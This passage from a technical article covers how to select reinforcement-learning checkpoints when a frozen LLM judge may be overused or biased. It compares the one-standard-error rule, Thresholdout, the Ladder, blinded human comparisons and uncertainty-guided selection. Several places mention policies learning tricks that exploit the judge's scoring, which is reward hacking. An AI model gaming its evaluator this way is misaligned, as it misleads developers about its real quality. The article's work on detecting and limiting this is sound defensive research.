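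Scoring one checkpoint is easy, but leaving the reporting judge alone afterwards is harder. If the developer dislikes the reported figure, changes the recipe and uses the same judge again, it has become another selecting judge. A reporting judge can also fail the first time it is used. GPT-4.1 would have failed this way in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, where much the same trick worked on it as on the gold-standard judge.

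### Stopping a little before the peak

The one-standard-error rule was first proposed for deciding how large a decision tree should be. As *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) explains, it selects the simplest model whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest. For checkpoints, distance from the initial policy can take the place of complexity:

1. Before the run, write down the frozen judge, the prompts, the spacing of checkpoints and the rule itself.
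2. Score every checkpoint on the same prompts and find the highest mean.
3. For each earlier checkpoint, subtract its score from the top checkpoint's score on every prompt. The mean of these differences is the shortfall, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error, where n is the number of prompts.
4. Keep the earliest checkpoint whose shortfall is at most one standard error.

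The first step is to limit reuse by fixing the stopping rule before seeing the results. A developer who settles the details afterwards can try several rules and keep the one that gives the result they like best. In their commonsense runs, Chang and colleagues fixed the protocol before training and the checkpoint choices before looking at the test results. Fixing the rule early sacrifices only flexibility, but it fails if the developer overrides the rule after seeing which checkpoint it picks.

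The third step uses differences between the checkpoints' scores because those scores share much of their error. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) shows how ignoring shared error can lead to the wrong choice. It fits nuclear data with an unknown number of peaks, called resonances. The original rule for choosing that number ignored the correlation between models fitted to the same data and chose far too few. A modified rule that allowed for the correlation came close to the true number at most energies.

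Stopping early loses little because the peak is flat. It also counteracts a growing bias that makes the frozen judge's score peak too late. The table applies the rule to the running example, with a standard error of 0.05.

| Bias per unit of d | KL distance at the frozen-judge peak (nats) | Quality there | KL distance under the rule (nats) | Quality there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 12.2 | 1.75 | 6.8 | 1.61 |
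| 0 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 12.0 | 1.74 |
| 0.1 | 33.1 | 1.73 | 21.1 | 1.79 |
| 0.2 | 54.6 | 1.48 | 36.9 | 1.69 |
| 0.4 | 148.4 | 0.00 | 109.8 | 0.63 |

*Invented biases. The calculation assumes closely spaced checkpoints and leaves out the noise in their scores.*

With an unbiased judge, the rule loses about 3 percent of the best quality. With a bias of 0.2, it recovers about two-thirds of what the peak rule loses. It can't rescue a run with a bias of 0.4, and it makes the result worse if the judge underrates the policy, because the score already peaks too early.

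A margin of one standard error protects against bias partly because the developer has few prompts. If the developer scores 40,000 prompts instead of 400, the standard error falls from 0.05 to 0.005. With a bias of 0.2, the chosen checkpoint's quality then falls from 1.69 to 1.56, because the rule stops closer to the misleading peak. A developer who is worried about bias should therefore set a minimum margin in points of score, whatever the number of prompts. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) describes one standard error as a convention, like the 5 percent significance level, and notes that a one-sided test at that level would use a margin of about 1.6 standard errors.

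*The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* found in simulations of regression models that the standard error estimate used by the rule was sometimes 50 to 100 percent too high or too low. This inaccuracy came from cross-validation, in which the models being tested share much of their training data, so it is less of a worry for judge scores on separate prompts. The rule also often predicted worse than taking the model with the lowest estimated error, because the measure had no bias for the rule's caution to correct.

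A variant in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) adds one standard error to each option's estimated loss and picks the option with the lowest total. For judge scores, a developer would subtract the standard error and pick the highest result. The options don't need to be ordered from simple to complex, so the method would also work for comparing separate runs. But if every checkpoint has the same standard error, the method selects the same checkpoint as the peak rule and doesn't reduce late stopping.

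### Limiting what the frozen judge reveals

Two methods from 2015 reduce the damage from adaptive reuse by restricting the scores that the developer sees.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. Their version compares a training set with a holdout set. For a frozen judge, the developer could divide the prompts into an open set, whose scores anyone may see, and a guarded set that only a program can access. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, the program handles each request as follows:

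1. Calculate the checkpoint's mean score on both sets.
2. If the means differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added to the threshold, return the open-set mean. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, return the guarded-set mean with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, refuse further requests.

A design can overfit to the guarded prompts only through what the developer learns about them. The developer learns almost nothing from most answers, and noise in the others hides the influence of any single prompt. In theory, the number of requests can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the guarded set, provided that few of them draw on the budget.

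Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 percent. The simulated analyst picked 500 of 10,000 random features whose correlations with the label agreed in both sets, then combined them into a classifier. An ordinary holdout put its accuracy at over 63 percent. Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, prevented this overfitting. In a second test, 20 of the features were weakly correlated with the label, and the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

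The main drawbacks are limited precision and the amount of data required. A threshold of 0.04 is 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas the two best checkpoints in the invented run with six checkpoints differ by only 0.1. Thresholdout could therefore detect that a recipe had overfitted to the open prompts, but it couldn't locate a peak. The formal guarantee also requires a very large guarded set. If a developer wants 600 answers, all within 0.05 of the truth with 95 percent confidence, and a budget of 10, the constants in the theorem imply a set of about 66 million prompts. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these constants for direct use, and their own experiment worked with much less data than the proof requires, but a developer who does the same no longer has the guarantee.

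Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for machine learning competitions, in which contestants submit predictions again and again and see their scores on a public leaderboard. For a frozen judge, it would work like this:

1. Record the best score so far.
2. Score the new candidate on the same prompts.
3. If it beats the record by more than a set margin, release its score and make that the new record.
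4. Otherwise, release the old record again.

The basic version also rounds each released score to a multiple of the margin. Another version sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the candidate's score and the record holder's.

In the invented run, a developer using a margin of 0.2 and no rounding would see 5.6, 6.0 and 6.3, and then 6.3 three more times. They would keep checkpoint 3, the one before the peak. Because the later scores stay hidden, the developer can no longer stop after successive declines, but can still stop after a set number of checkpoints without a new best score.

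Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with an attack on 4,000 yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random answers, keeps the submissions that appear to do well, and takes a majority vote among them. An ordinary leaderboard overstated the result more as submissions accumulated. With the Ladder, the overstatement was no larger than the luckiest of that many random submissions would produce, because each new record makes the next harder to achieve.

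The Ladder's error bound for k submissions and n examples is proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the bound by only 1.4, whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow tenfold. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard. Because there had been little overfitting in that competition, the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm in ordinary use but provides little evidence about how well it protects against overfitting.

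Blum and Hardt also suggest why reusing a holdout often does less damage than the theory allows. People who only check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are informally following the Ladder. This fits MacDermott's view that overfitting to a validation set is usually a modest problem.

The protection weakens if a developer keeps several records. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. By the same reasoning, a developer who starts a new Ladder for each of 30 runs could need 30 times as many prompts for the same guarantee, so keeping one record for the whole programme is better.

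Neither method helps with a biased judge. Both keep the released score close to the judge's mean over unlimited prompts, which is Q + B. If a policy learns a trick that earns an extra point on almost every prompt, the scores on the open and guarded sets still agree, and the Ladder records a new best score.

### Asking people to compare two checkpoints

Having human raters grade every checkpoint is expensive, but the developer can have them compare just two, the checkpoint at the frozen-judge peak and an earlier one, such as the one the one-standard-error rule selects. For each prompt, the raters see a response from each checkpoint in random order, without knowing which checkpoint wrote which, and pick the better response.

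Suppose that raters would prefer one checkpoint in a share p of comparisons. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting the preference if the number of comparisons is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the 80 percent chance of detection. For a 55 percent preference, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.42)² / 0.0025, or about 780 comparisons. At five minutes each, they would take 65 hours. The comparisons should use different prompts, because ten opinions on the same pair of responses provide much less information than one opinion on each of ten pairs.

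Whether 780 comparisons are enough depends on how badly the judge has misplaced the peak. The next table compares the frozen-judge peak with the choice under the one-standard-error rule. It assumes quality in the running example is on the same scale as Bai and colleagues' reward-model scores, where a response with a one-point advantage is preferred 73 percent of the time.

| Bias per unit of d | Raters preferring the earlier checkpoint | Comparisons needed |
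|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.6% | about 7,300 |
| 0.2 | 55.3% | about 690 |
| 0.4 | 65.3% | about 80 |

*Calculated from the running example, for illustration only.*

Detecting a severe bias therefore takes relatively few comparisons. Most budgets don't allow enough comparisons to detect a small bias, but a small bias also does little damage. An inconclusive result doesn't prove that the checkpoints are equally good, since 780 comparisons leave a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. The developer should decide beforehand which checkpoint to keep in that case. The earlier one is usually safer, because it gives up little quality if the judge is unbiased and can avoid a much larger loss if the judge's bias grows quickly.

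Human comparisons can fail for the same reasons as a reporting judge. Hurried raters may prefer a confident tone or leave citations unchecked. Repeating the test also creates a new selection problem. A developer who compares 20 pairs of equally good checkpoints, using separate prompts for each, has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one preference that is significant at the 5 percent level.

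### Choosing without a second judge

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, released in November 2025, avoids the need for a second judge by reusing the training logs. It scores a checkpoint in four steps:

1. Collect the questions from the training steps just before the checkpoint, normally the last 100 steps. The policy answered each question eight times.
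2. For each question, average the rewards of the answers. Also average the negative log-probability per token, which is high when the policy was unsure what to write.
3. Keep only the few percent of questions with the highest uncertainty.
4. Use the average reward on those questions as the checkpoint's score.

The researchers argue that success on questions the policy finds hard is a better sign of general ability than success on easy ones. The logs already contain everything the method needs, so it takes almost no extra compute.

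The paper tested the uncertainty method on three small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Falcon3-1B, with three sets of mathematical training problems and three random seeds for each combination. Every run lasted 1,000 steps and produced ten checkpoints. The paper compared the method with keeping the last checkpoint and with keeping the one with the highest average reward, measured on validation questions, on recent training questions, or only on the training questions with the highest rewards. It reports that the uncertainty method gave the best accuracy, or nearly tied for it, in 20 of 36 combinations of model, training set and test.

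The average gains are smaller than that count might suggest:

| Test | Uncertainty method | Last checkpoint | Highest validation reward | Highest training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.1% | 37.6% | 38.2% | 38.3% |
| Minerva Math | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 10.5% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 23.1% | 20.4% | 19.8% | 19.6% |

*Mean accuracy over the nine combinations of model and training set, calculated from the published results.*

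The method clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint on two of the four tests, MATH-500 and AMC 2023. It was ahead by 0.4 points on a third and level on the fourth. The researchers had used MATH-500 to decide what percentage of questions to keep, so the gain there includes some selection bias. AMC 2023 has only 50 problems, according to the paper, so each is worth two points. The score can also be noisy because it may be based on few questions. With eight questions per step, 100 steps cover 800 questions. The researchers kept 3 percent for the smallest model on one training set, which would be only 24 of those 800.

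In these experiments, the reward came from checking mathematical answers, so there was little judge bias to exploit. If a judge supplied the reward, the method would select checkpoints by the training judge's score on a subset of questions. The policy would have had the most opportunity to exploit that judge, and a trick that earns high rewards on every question would raise the score on the subset too. The method would still let the developer save an outside judge for reporting.

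Chang and colleagues tested a rule that selects a checkpoint by majority vote, without a judge or an answer key. For each question, they found the most common answer among all the checkpoints in a run, then kept the checkpoint that matched these answers most often. Over 60 mathematical runs, the chosen checkpoint was 0.15 points more accurate than the final one, with a confidence interval that included zero. The rule needs short answers that a program can match, and it depends on the majority of checkpoints usually being right. If most of a reinforcement learning run came after the peak, the most common answers would come from overoptimized checkpoints.
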